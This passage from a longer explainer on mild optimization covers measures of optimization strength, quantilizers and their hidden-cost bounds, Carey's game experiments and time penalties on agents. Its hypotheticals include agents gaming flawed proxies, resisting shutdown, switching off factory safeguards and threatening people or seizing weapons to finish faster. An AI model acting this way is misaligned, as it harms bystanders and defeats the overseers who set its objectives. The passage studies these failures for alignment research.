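In one of their tasks, a model gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes with a noisy ruler. To estimate R*, the researchers test how accurately the model measures a block when that is its only job, then simulate the towers it would build with that accuracy. For example, if the model's actual towers average 17 cm, while random pairs would average 15 cm and full use of its ability would give 18 cm, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15)/(18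 − 15) = 2/3.

Most of the models, all from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts urging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The method therefore detects unused ability that a performance score would miss. But it measures only the share of its ability that an agent uses, not how much ability that is. A weak program that does its best scores 1 and may be harmless, while a far more capable system could be dangerous at 0.1. The method also assumes that the agent tries its best in the simpler tests. If it held back there, R* would look too low.

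### Six conditions and what they leave

A measure in bits depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so it leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Using utilities instead of ranks would include this, but utility functions have no natural zero or unit. Multiplying every utility by 10 or adding 5 to it leaves an agent's choices the same, so neither change should affect how much optimization the agent is measured as having done.

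In 2023 two researchers looked for a measure that could do for optimization what Claude Shannon's theory did for information. They assumed a finite set of outcomes. Let *p* be the probabilities of the outcomes by default, *p*ₐ the probabilities if the agent takes action *a*, and *u* its utility function. They wanted the measure OP(*p*, *p*ₐ, *u*) to meet six formal conditions:

1. Continuity: OP varies continuously with *p*, *p*ₐ and *u*.
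2. Invariance under scaling: multiplying *u* by a positive constant does not change OP.
3. Invariance under translation: adding a constant to *u* does not change OP.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP is 0 whenever *p*ₐ and *p* give the same expected utility.
5. Strict monotonicity: if action *a* gives a higher expected utility than action *b*, it has a higher OP.
6. Convex-linearity: if the agent takes *a* with probability λ and *b* otherwise, the resulting OP is λ times that of *a* plus (1 − λ) times that of *b*.

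A seventh, informal condition was that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should provide some insight that expected utility does not.

They proved that a measure meets the first six conditions if and only if it is the expected value, under *p*ₐ, of a rescaled and shifted copy of *u*. The copy must average zero under *p* and depend continuously on *p* and *u*. In the proof, condition 6 means that OP is an average of scores for individual outcomes, and condition 5 means that those scores rank every gamble exactly as *u* does. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, two functions that rank every gamble the same way can differ only by rescaling and shifting.

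The result is an impossibility only when combined with the seventh condition. With scores of 1 for a pink car and 0 otherwise, one measure that passes all six is the increase in the probability that a car is pink. Designers had that number already. A cleverer choice of unit might still reveal something new, so the theorem is evidence against an interesting measure of this kind, not a proof that none exists. (It also needs an exception for a utility function that scores every outcome the same. By condition 2, shrinking any *u* toward zero leaves OP unchanged, and conditions 1 and 4 would then make OP zero for every *u*.)

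Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over the possible results of an action, meets conditions 2, 3 and 6 but fails the others. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the outcome with utility 3 scores 0.58 bits. A coin toss between the outcomes with utilities 0 and 4 scores higher, at 0.79 bits, even though its expected utility is only 2. The measure also gives a positive score to doing nothing, which amounts to picking an outcome at random from the default distribution. When there are very many outcomes, a random pick scores about 1.44 bits on average.

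### Distance from a starting distribution

Garrabrant suggested giving up condition 6 and measuring the minimum amount an agent would have to disturb the default probabilities to do at least as well as it did. Any disturbance beyond that minimum was unnecessary and would not count.

This requires a measure of disturbance, and the usual choice is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q it is:

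D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, and swapping them usually changes it. For example, if Q gives a pink car a probability of 0.5 and P gives it 0.999, D(P‖Q) is 0.99 bits but D(Q‖P) is 4.0 bits, because the probability of not getting a pink car is 0.5 under Q and only 0.001 under P. Garrabrant's measure uses the second order, with the default distribution first. It meets the first five conditions, again except for the trivial utility function.

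With language models, researchers usually put the new distribution first, and compare a model's answers after optimization with its answers before. The simplest method to analyze is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model draws *n* answers, a scoring program rates them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. The standard formula for its KL divergence, in nats, is:

ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, give every possible answer a percentile *u*, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, while the best of *n* draws has probability density *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(*n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹) for the winning answer, which equals ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*. The average of ln *u* is −1/*n*, so the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

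For *n* = 16 the formula gives 2.77 − 0.94 ≈ 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits. It grows slowly, so even 60,000 draws come to only about 10 nats. (A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction *q* of its base distribution has a divergence of at most log₂(1/*q*) bits.)

The derivation assumes that no two answers have the same score and that the model is very unlikely to draw the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. If the most likely answer has probability δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. With 16 draws and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. But for a model that can only answer yes or no, with equal probability, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, no matter how many answers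 are drawn.

Bits from different measures are not interchangeable. The best of 16 draws has a KL divergence of 2.6 bits but averages 4.9 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Even values of KL divergence are not comparable across training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* plots a stand-in for true reward against KL divergence. In its experiments, reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimization. Some of a model's changes are unrelated to the reward and increase KL divergence without improving any score.

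### Could a measure set an agent's mildness?

A mildness parameter would have to distinguish between the two earlier plans for painting a car pink. The first plan stops after the paint and has a 0.999 chance of success, while the second adds cameras and a guard and has a 0.9999 chance. Suppose the car would end up pink half the time without the agent, random actions do no better, and the guarded plan is the best the agent can manage.

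| Measure | Paint and stop | Add cameras and a guard |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's measure, on average | 0.999 bits | 0.9999 bits |
| Increase in the probability of a pink car | 0.499 | 0.4999 |
| Goal-directedness | 0.998 | 1 |
| KL divergence, new distribution first | 0.989 bits | 0.999 bits |
| Garrabrant's measure | 4.0 bits | 5.6 bits |

Only Garrabrant's measure clearly separates the plans. Each further tenfold cut in the chance of failure adds about 1.7 bits, so a limit of 5 bits would allow the first plan and rule out the second. That is close to what a mildness parameter should do. But this limit would also rule out any plan that needs to be very reliable, such as a design for aircraft brakes, and the set of plans it allows would shift with every change to the default probabilities.

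Garrabrant's measure also doesn't distinguish a safe plan from a harmful one with the same chance of success. If the agent's objective counts only pink cars, buying the paint and stealing it get the same number of bits. Similarly, opening a safe takes 20 bits whether it holds a cake recipe or missile launch codes. Any measure based only on the objective and the probabilities of its scores has this limitation, because the harm lies in what the objective leaves out.

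KL divergence over the agent's actions can do better here, since stealing paint may be rare in the reference distribution. But it doesn't distinguish harmful rare actions from harmless ones. If people take some action one time in a million, an agent that always takes it has a divergence of about 20 bits, whether the action is an odd brushstroke or sabotage.

A small divergence does not show that an agent is safe, either. Suppose people commit some catastrophic act with probability one in a billion, and an agent behaves exactly as they do except that it commits the act with probability one in a thousand. Its divergence from them is only about 0.02 bits, less than a tenth of the divergence that results from picking the better of two answers.

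An agent can outsource optimization to another system, so it matters whether designers measure the agent's choice of action or the outcome. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one of which starts a powerful optimizer. Pressing that button is at most a 1-bit choice among actions, but the outcome may measure hundreds of bits. A mild agent's designers would want to count the second system's optimization, and a measure on outcomes would do so. To apply that measure in advance, though, they would have to predict what the second system will achieve.

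A more modest option is to give each design its own strength parameter, such as *n* in best-of-*n* sampling. Theoretical work often assumes such a parameter. For example, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes an optimizer with a power *k*. At *k* = 0 it leaves the world's probabilities unchanged, and as *k* rises, the expected score never falls and approaches its maximum. These conditions order the settings of one optimizer but do not fix a scale, since replacing *k* with *k*² would also satisfy them.

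*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a reason to want a way to measure and adjust optimization strength. It proves that for any amount of information about the true reward, there is a proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the status quo, although a sufficiently capable agent would generally cause a catastrophe. The proof shows only that a good level of constraint exists. Designers still have to find it, and without a common scale they cannot transfer a safe level from one design to another.

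## Does choosing at random among good actions solve the problem?

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer in 2015. A fraction *q* sets its strength, and a short proof links *q* to the expected amount of harm. MIRI's announcement gives the example of a system built to win money on the stock market. A maximizer might crash the market, since its utility function counts only the winnings. A quantilizer would pick at random from strategies that score well and that people might plausibly use.

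### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which is a trusted probability distribution over actions, and a proxy that scores actions. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected proxy score, keeps the top-ranked actions whose base probabilities add up to *q*, and discards the rest. It then picks one of the remaining actions at random, with probability proportional to that action's base probability.

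If γ(*a*) is the base probability of action *a*, the quantilizer takes the action with probability γ(*a*)/*q* if it is above the cutoff and 0 if it is below. An action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left. Here is the calculation for a made-up distribution of plans for painting a car pink, with *q* = 0.1:

| Plan | Base probability | Chance that the car ends up pink | Quantilizer's probability |
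|---|---|---|---|
| Paint it, then add cameras and a guard | 0.1% | 0.9999 | 1% |
| Three coats in a spray booth | 3.9% | 0.999 | 39% |
| Two coats from a spray can | 16% | 0.99 | 60% |
| One coat with a brush | 50% | 0.9 | 0% |
| Ask a friend to do it | 30% | 0.7 | 0% |

The first two plans use up 4 of the 10 percentage points, so only 6 of the spray can's 16 points count. The quantilizer succeeds 99.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.8% for someone who draws plans from the base distribution. It posts a guard one time in a hundred, whereas a maximizer would always post one. With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it always takes the best action that has any base probability.

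A real agent cannot list every action, but it can sample them. To approximate *q* = 0.01, it could draw 10,000 actions from the base distribution, score them, and pick one of the best 100 at random. Taking the single best of 100 draws is simpler but not equivalent, because about 37% of the time none of the 100 is in the top 1%.

### Why the fraction limits hidden cost

The hidden cost *c*(*a*) of an action is the harm it does that the proxy doesn't count. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution, because the quantilizer either divides its probability by *q*, gives it less than that, or drops it. If hidden costs are never negative, it follows that:

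expected hidden cost = Σ Q(*a*) · *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ γ(*a*) · *c*(*a*)

Here Q(*a*) is the quantilizer's probability of taking *a*, and the last sum is the expected hidden cost under the base distribution. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and one with *q* = 0.01 at most 100 times.

Suppose one plan in a million does 10,000 units of hidden harm and the rest do none. A plan drawn from the base distribution then has an expected harm of 0.01 units. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks the harmful plan with a probability of at most one in 10,000, so its expected harm is at most 1 unit. If the harmful plan also has the highest score, a maximizer always picks it and does 10,000 units of harm.

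The designers don't need to know which plan is harmful. As *Embedded Agency* points out, they can decide how much expected cost they will accept and calculate *q* from it. With an average hidden cost of 0.01 and a limit of 0.5, they would set *q* to 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better tradeoff under the same assumptions, which are that hidden costs are never negative and average at most *k* under the base distribution. Because the costs could otherwise be anything, the theorem is about the worst case, in which an adversary who knows the agent's strategy decides which actions carry them.

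The adversary would put all the cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If the agent has made some action 50 times as likely, the expected cost can be 50*k*. Limiting the worst-case cost therefore means limiting how many times likelier the agent can make any action. If that limit is 1/*q*, the agent gets the highest average score by raising the best action to the limit, then the next best, until it has used up all its probability, which makes it a quantilizer. Keeping the best of 100 draws also makes no action more than 100 times as likely, but it averages the 99.0th percentile, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 averages the 99.5th for the same worst-case cost.

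In practice, no adversary chooses which actions have hidden harms. If harm were unrelated to score, a quantilizer would cause no more harm on average than sampling from the base distribution. But selecting actions with high scores also favors actions whose scores are overestimates, so Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, expects the worst case to become more realistic as *q* approaches 0.

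The same result shows how to choose *q* when the hidden cost is the amount by which the proxy overestimates the true value. The expected true value is then at least the average proxy score minus *k*/*q*. Suppose that *k* is 0.01 and that scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that very high scores are rare but have no upper limit:

| *q* | Average proxy score | Highest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
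|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 5.6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 7.9 | 10 | −2.1 |

The best setting here is 0.01. At 0.001 the guarantee is worse than doing nothing, but the proxy score is higher than ever, so an operator who watches only the score would see steady improvement. *Embedded Agency* calls quantilization risky because lowering the setting seems to improve performance until the system fails, which may happen suddenly.

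If the score cannot exceed 1, the agent has less to gain from a small *q*. With scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the same *k*, the best *q* is about 0.14.

### When imitating or maximizing is safer

The theorem assumes that an action can be worse than its score suggests but never better. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops that assumption and models true performance as the proxy score plus a hidden effect that can be good or bad. Human demonstrations supply the base distribution, and their average hidden effect is no worse than −*k*. The best strategy then depends on how large the hidden effects can be.

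If hidden benefits have an upper limit *b* but hidden harm has none, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, namely the average score minus *k*/*q* minus *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The last term can be large. Suppose almost every action has a hidden benefit of 1, while one in a million does 999,999 units of harm. The average hidden effect is zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may take the harmful action 100 times as often, making the average hidden effect −99.

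If hidden harm has a limit and hidden benefits do not, either maximizing or imitating gives the best guarantee. A maximizer loses at most that limit, and an imitator loses at most *k* on average. Carey proves that every other strategy has a worst case no better than a weighted average of those two guarantees, so it can't beat the better of the two.

If neither harm nor benefit has a limit, only imitating the demonstrators has any guarantee. A quantilizer necessarily takes some actions more often than the demonstrators and others less often. An adversary can assign enormous harm to an action the quantilizer takes more often and enormous benefit to one it takes less often, so that the two cancel out in the demonstrations but not in the quantilizer's behavior.

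The third case may be the most realistic for an agent with a broad, open-ended job, because even ordinary actions can have large, unforeseen benefits or harms. Quantilization suits narrower tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, the objective and the demonstrations together cover everything important, and the agent won't make large unseen benefits rarer.

Carey's analysis also counts against some common compromises between imitation and optimization. Many algorithms maximize a weighted sum of the two. If such an algorithm selects a single action with a base probability of one in a million, the action's hidden cost could be a million times *k*. With a continuous range of actions, the hidden cost has no upper limit.

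### Experiments on games and control tasks

Carey then tested quantilizers on modified versions of three standard simulated tasks. Each agent got a flawed proxy, while Carey tracked the true reward.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | Distance to the right | Fewer time steps to the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
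| Hopper: move a one-legged robot forward | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for time between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

Carey played Mountain Car by hand, recorded the Hopper demonstrations with a student volunteer in about four hours, and took the pinball games from an existing dataset. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction, *q*. The imitator learned from all the demonstrations, and the maximizer was a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy. The results cover *q* = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each, although the method description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5.

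The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizer on all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but those with larger fractions did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is more favorable than the detailed results.

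The pattern of results also doesn't match the theory. Only Video Pinball meets the theorem's assumptions, because its hidden effect is only ever a penalty, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. Carey's explanation is that the Hopper demonstrations with the most forward lean were also better by the true measure. The experiments therefore support filtering demonstrations when the proxy tracks the goal among them, but they barely test the guarantee. The networks only approximated the quantilizer's distribution and learned from a limited sample of demonstrations, either of which can break the bound.

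### Where would a safe base distribution come from?

The theorem takes the base distribution as given, but much of the difficulty lies in finding a suitable one, because randomness alone does not make an agent safe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base distribution among the decision rules it analyzes. Suppose an agent can reach 99 outcomes if it stays on and only one if it allows people to switch it off, and its base distribution gives all 100 equal probability. Averaged over every possible ranking of the outcomes, the agent will choose to stay on 99% of the time, whatever the value of *q*. Using a distribution of human actions instead could make resisting shutdown rare.

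The obvious source of candidate actions is a model of human behavior. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) suggests training a language model on human text and prompting it to describe how a good person would carry out the task. This is practical, but the model might produce the plan of someone who only believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person makes the plans more useful but also more dangerous. For instance, the model might imitate a biologist whose beneficial invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

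Lowering *q* adds to the problem, because the agent then selects outputs that are less typical of people. Jermyn worries that a rare, high-scoring output could come from the model imitating a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant human biologist. A commenter replied that the resources needed for filtering mattered less than whether the training distribution was already safe. A variant by Taylor, which requires low impact only in a restricted domain, might also provide safety. MIRI's announcement suggests that this variant could bring the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in cost, but Jermyn could not see where the improvement came from.

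A very accurate model of a person might predict with near certainty that the person will do one particular thing, which would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. One answer is to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of a list of options or the words the person has just been thinking of, and to use the resulting spread of actions. But some details do matter, and varying the temperature of the room, for example, would produce worse decisions about whether to wear a jacket.

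The guarantee also depends on the average hidden harm, which designers would have to estimate. This is hard when the harm is rare and severe. In the earlier example, one plan in a million does all the harm. To show with 95% confidence that harmful plans are no more common than that, testers would need to draw about three million plans without getting a harmful one, and judge each plan correctly.

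The computation required is another obstacle. Finding an action in the top fraction *q* takes about 1/*q* draws, but yields only log₂(1/*q*) bits of optimization. Jermyn doubts that this can compete with training a larger model for longer. If the training data includes scores, though, designers can ask the model directly for behavior in, for example, the top 5% of scores. They could also train a second model on filtered outputs, so that they do most of the computation only once.

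For smaller fractions, one proposal is to train the agent against a second system that learns to find hidden harms. This gives a practical algorithm, but it protects only against harms that the second system can learn to recognize. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design engineers could build.

### When the top fraction is itself bad

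Armstrong has described two ways a poor choice of *q* can spoil the result, even with a good base distribution. If *q* is too large, the top fraction includes many mediocre actions and the agent achieves little. If *q* is too small, every remaining action may do serious hidden harm. For example, suppose one action in 1,000 fools the camera that checks the paint, and these actions get the highest scores. The agent then fools the camera 1% of the time with *q* = 0.1, 10% of the time with *q* = 0.01, and always with *q* = 0.001.

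In Armstrong's third case no setting helps, because the only way to get a high score is to do a lot of harm. The 1/*q* bound on expected harm still holds in all three cases, but it is useful only if the agent can do valuable work while staying within it. Armstrong takes the third case mainly as a sign that the designers chose a terrible proxy.

One alternative is to choose at random among actions whose score is within a few percent of the maximum, however rare they are. This avoids mediocre actions but makes it more likely that every remaining action is harmful. Armstrong suggests arranging the task so that an ordinary, safe plan already scores close to the maximum. To get one paperclip, the designers could cap the utility at one paperclip and give the AI simple tools for melting and stretching steel. If one safe plan scores well, many similar plans probably do too, and a random pick would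 usually be one of them. The approach requires people to foresee a safe plan, which is easier for making a paperclip than for curing cancer.

Under Taylor's assumptions, discarding the highest-scoring actions as well would lower the average score without improving the guarantee. Those actions are the most suspicious, but the designers know only the average hidden harm and not which actions cause it. When actions vary in many ways, a quantilizer may also rarely pick from the very top. *AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* (2023), from the research program AI Safety Camp, analyzes a quantilizer that minimizes a loss. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the best point, and nearby options are equally likely. In 1,000 dimensions, more than 99% of the quantilizer's picks would have a loss within 1% of the cutoff.

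### Is a quantilizer only a weaker maximizer?

A critic argued in 2021 that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a maximizer that can output only about log₂(1/*q*) bits. For *q* = 0.001 that is about 10 bits, so the maximizer chooses the best of about a thousand messages. The best message makes up about a thousandth of them, so a quantilizer that draws from the top thousandth must do at least as well. Conversely, about one in a thousand strategies on a long random list is in the top thousandth, and the maximizer needs only about 10 bits, plus a constant number to describe the list, to point to the first of these. MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and found it unsatisfactory, so the critic considered quantilizers a failure too.

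The argument compares how well the two agents score and assumes that strategies are computer programs, with short programs more likely than long ones. Under that base distribution, a few bits could be enough to start a powerful optimizer, and the quantilizer would be dangerous. If the base distribution consists of human actions, 10 bits only pick out one of about a thousand things a person might have done. The two agents' scores can be equivalent under either distribution, while the expected harm differs enormously.

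A satisficer may turn into a maximizer because a maximizer would meet its threshold. Taylor's quantilizer offers some protection against this because it is unlikely to hand control to a maximizer if people rarely do so. If the base probability of doing so is one in a million and *q* = 0.01, the agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of doing it in each decision. This protection disappears if the base distribution reflects a world in which people routinely hand difficult tasks to powerful AI systems.

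According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer also has no special reason to preserve its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds a new agent. The stability theorem for consequentialist agents, which rules out such random choices, supports this view. Gillen accepts that quantilizers are not always reflectively stable and suggests penalizing plans that gain much more power than expected. A commenter on the essay said that quantilizing agents can be stable, citing work by Alex Appel that was not yet public.

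### How the bound grows over many steps

The guarantee covers a single decision. An agent that quantilizes at every step can make a *sequence* of actions far more than 1/*q* times as likely. With *q* = 0.5, each step can double the probability, so after 20 steps the factor can reach 2²⁰, or about a million.

For example, suppose a factory has 20 safeguards, and at each of 20 inspections the operator either leaves one on or switches it off for maintenance. People do each half the time, and the proxy scores switching it off slightly higher because production runs faster. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5, applied at each inspection, switches off all 20. People would do this only about once in a million runs, even though they make each individual choice half the time. If losing all 20 safeguards does 10,000 units of harm, the expected harm rises from about 0.01 units to 10,000.

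The growth is much slower if costs add up and the cost of each step doesn't depend on the other steps. If each of 20 steps has an expected hidden cost of 0.01 under the base distribution, the total is 0.2, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 at most doubles it to 0.4. Taylor's original analysis includes this case, but it excludes harm that results from a combination of harmless steps.

The agent could instead quantilize over whole plans, including its response to each thing that might happen. A fraction of 0.01 for the entire plan then limits any increase in hidden harm to a factor of 100. But if the agent spreads this evenly over 20 steps, it can discard only about the worst 21% of actions at each step. Drawing complete plans is also impractical. Gillen proposes drawing one action at a time, each conditional on those before it, so that together they follow the distribution for the whole plan.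 A commenter objected that distributions over plans rarely break down into such steps exactly, and that approximations could bring the original problem back.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) had already adapted quantilization to learning over many steps. According to Carey, its analysis covers ergodic problems, which are roughly those where the agent can always return to states it has left. The analysis therefore doesn't cover irreversible mistakes. The agent's designers must also supply a threshold, and the paper leaves open when the agent could set one for itself.

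In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy developed "quantilal control", which takes the structure of a sequential task into account. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a limited number of states, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Hidden costs take the form of an unknown penalty on each state. The designers supply a reference policy, which plays the part of the base distribution, and assume a limit η on the average penalty under that policy. The quantilal policy is the one that maximizes:

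average reward − η · (largest ratio, over all states, of time the agent spends there to time the reference policy spends there)

Time here means a share of steps, weighted so that later steps usually count for less. For example, if the reference policy spends 1% of its time in a server room and the agent spends 3%, the ratio is 3. If no other state has a higher ratio and η is 0.1, the agent loses 0.3 from its average reward.

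The formula compares how often the two policies reach each state, so factors for individual steps do not automatically multiply. In the factory example, if the states record which safeguards are off, the state with all 20 off would have a ratio of about a million. The agent would avoid that state and might switch off a few safeguards instead. If the states recorded only whether the most recent safeguard was off, the ratio would be 2 and the method would fail to detect the danger. The designers therefore have to know what the states must record.

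Kosoy proved that when the weight on later rewards shrinks by a constant factor at each step, some quantilal policy depends only on the current state. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random and may depend on where the agent starts. An algorithm can find such a policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. The method requires a complete and correct model of the task. Kosoy planned to extend it to agents that learn how their environment works as they act, with a human advisor's behavior as the reference policy.

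### Deriving the fraction from uncertainty about the proxy

Gillen tries to choose *q* based on how much the designers know about the proxy. The agent has a probability distribution over each plan's true value instead of a single proxy score. A narrow distribution means the agent is confident about the plan's value. The designers also need a generalization bound, a limit *B* on the average error of these predictions over plans from the base distribution. They can estimate *B* by testing the predictions on plans kept out of training.

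The error for a plan is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the agent assigned to its true value, so being confidently wrong is very costly. Taylor's inequality then limits the average error over the plans the agent actually chooses:

average error on chosen plans + C ≤ (*B* + C)/*q*

The constant C only ensures that no term is negative. For any strategy, 1/*q* is the largest factor by which the strategy increases a plan's probability relative to the base distribution. The agent chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case value across all possible true utility functions that satisfy the inequality. A lower *q* lets it favor high-scoring plans more strongly but weakens the limit on its errors, so it uses the *q* that best balances these effects. The agent can optimize harder as the predictions become more reliable.

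The resulting strategy is often a quantilizer, but not always. If its predictions for the highest-scoring plans are too uncertain, the agent excludes those plans too. This makes sense because the agent, unlike Taylor's, has information about where its estimates are unreliable. Gillen learned only shortly before publication that Taylor had published a very similar proof, which measures error as the average distance between the proxy and the true value. With that measure, the best strategy is always a quantilizer.

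The bound may be very loose. Gillen cites a theoretical bound of about 16% on the error rate of a program that reads handwritten digits, whose actual error rate is about 1.8%. A bound that loose would make an agent much more cautious than it needs to be, and its operators would be tempted to override the bound. One commenter feared that people would keep allowing a little more optimization, since each step does little damage, and would notice only afterward that they had crossed a dangerous threshold. Gillen agreed but thought that people might be less inclined to adjust a setting derived from theory than one chosen by hand.

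Another commenter said of the overall approach that nearly every method of restraining an agent is optimal for some worst-case problem. A proof of optimality therefore doesn't show that a method suits the uncertainty designers face. In Gillen's version, the tests must come from the same distribution as the plans in the bound, and somebody must know the true value of those plans. Any harm the evaluators overlook would not appear in *B*.

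The AI Safety Camp team, which was trying to build on this idea, concluded that an agent with ideal beliefs about the true utility function should maximize its expected utility. But real agents have only approximate beliefs, which are in effect another proxy. In one of the team's simulations, some actions had reliable scores and others had very noisy ones. An agent that could tell them apart would avoid the noisy actions, but with estimated beliefs, the highest scores again came with lower true value. Adding beliefs about the errors in the first set of beliefs would only recreate the problem, since the added beliefs would also be approximate. The team was still testing whether softer optimization works better than maximizing with imperfect beliefs.

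## Can penalties on effort, time or computing power make an agent mild?

A quantilizer needs a description of ordinary behavior to stay close to. Limiting an agent's effort looks simpler, because a clock or an electricity meter works the same way for any task. An agent that has only an hour, or that loses points for every hour it takes, might paint the car and stop.

### Three places to put the limit

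Designers can cap effort from outside, put a cost on effort into the agent's own objective, or penalize effort during training.

| Design | What it might count | Who counts | What it does to the agent's aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Moves of look-ahead, minutes, tokens (short pieces of text) | A program outside the agent | Nothing. The agent still does as well as it can within the cap |
| Cost in the objective | Hours, energy, computation | The agent, when it predicts what each plan will use | It trades effort against success |
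| Training penalty | Computation or tokens used in training | The training program | This depends on what the agent learns, since no one charges it after training |

Both precedents that Taylor and colleagues gave, limited search depth and early stopping, are caps. If every chess position offers 30 legal moves, a program that looks two moves ahead examines 900 positions, and one that looks four moves ahead examines 810,000. The depth cap works partly because no chess move can give the program more computing power. An agent that acts in the wider world could buy a faster computer, and a cap doesn't remove its reason to do so. Early stopping limits only the training, not how hard the finished model searches for plans.

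### Subtracting time from the score

In 2019 Linda Linsefors proposed an objective with a built-in charge for time. The agent chooses both a plan and a finishing time T, and maximizes:

U(T) − λT

U(T) is a task score that has an upper limit and depends only on the state of the world at time T. The designers choose λ, the penalty for each hour. They let the agent choose T because they don't know in advance when extra effort will stop being worth the penalty. The agent never takes longer than the range of possible scores divided by λ. If scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01, that limit is 100 hours.

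Here are four made-up plans for the pink car, with the resulting score at three values of λ:

| Plan | Hours | Chance of a pink car | λ = 0.000001 | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One coat | 2 | 0.99 | 0.9900 | 0.9898 | 0.9700 |
| Two coats and a check | 5 | 0.999 | 0.9990 | 0.9985 | 0.9490 |
| Two coats, cameras and a guard | 100 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9899 | −0.0001 |

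At the lowest λ, the agent posts the guard. At 0.0001 it applies two coats and checks them, and at 0.01 it applies one coat. Above 0.495, it does nothing. So λ controls how mild the agent is, at least for these four plans.

But suppose there is a fifth plan, in which the agent threatens the staff of a body shop until they drop their other work. This takes one hour and has a 0.99 chance of success. At λ = 0.0001 it scores 0.9899 and loses to the two coats, but at λ = 0.01 it scores 0.98 and beats the single coat. A designer who raised λ to make the agent milder would therefore have led it to threaten people. A commenter on the proposal gave a more extreme example, in which parts for a widget take weeks to arrive through normal channels. An AI trying to finish quickly might seize control of nuclear weapons and hold the world to ransom so that everyone at the factory works without a break.

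As another commenter noted, an agent with this penalty still searches all combinations of plans and finishing times for the best one. At λ = 0.01, saving a minute is worth as much as raising the chance of success by 0.00017, and the agent would accept any amount of harm outside its objective to save that minute. Linsefors acknowledged that the penalty does little about side effects the designers haven't tried to specify.

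One repair is to penalize the agent only for time beyond an allowance of five hours. The agent then gains nothing by rushing, and it chooses the two coats, which score 0.999. The guard adds 95 penalized hours and is no longer worthwhile at λ = 0.01. But the designers have to know how long the job should take, which Linsefors wanted to avoid. If the paint arrives a day late, every honest plan exceeds the allowance and threats become attractive again. The penalty also gives the agent no reason to hold back within the five hours.

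### Charging for thought

A penalty on thinking targets optimization more directly, because searching for a better plan is a kind of thinking. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* illustrates the idea with a machine that sells tickets. Each ticket costs *c* and shows a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The player can buy as many tickets as they like and then cashes in the one with the highest number. Each ticket represents a plan, its number represents the plan's value, and *c* represents the penalty for thinking of the plan.

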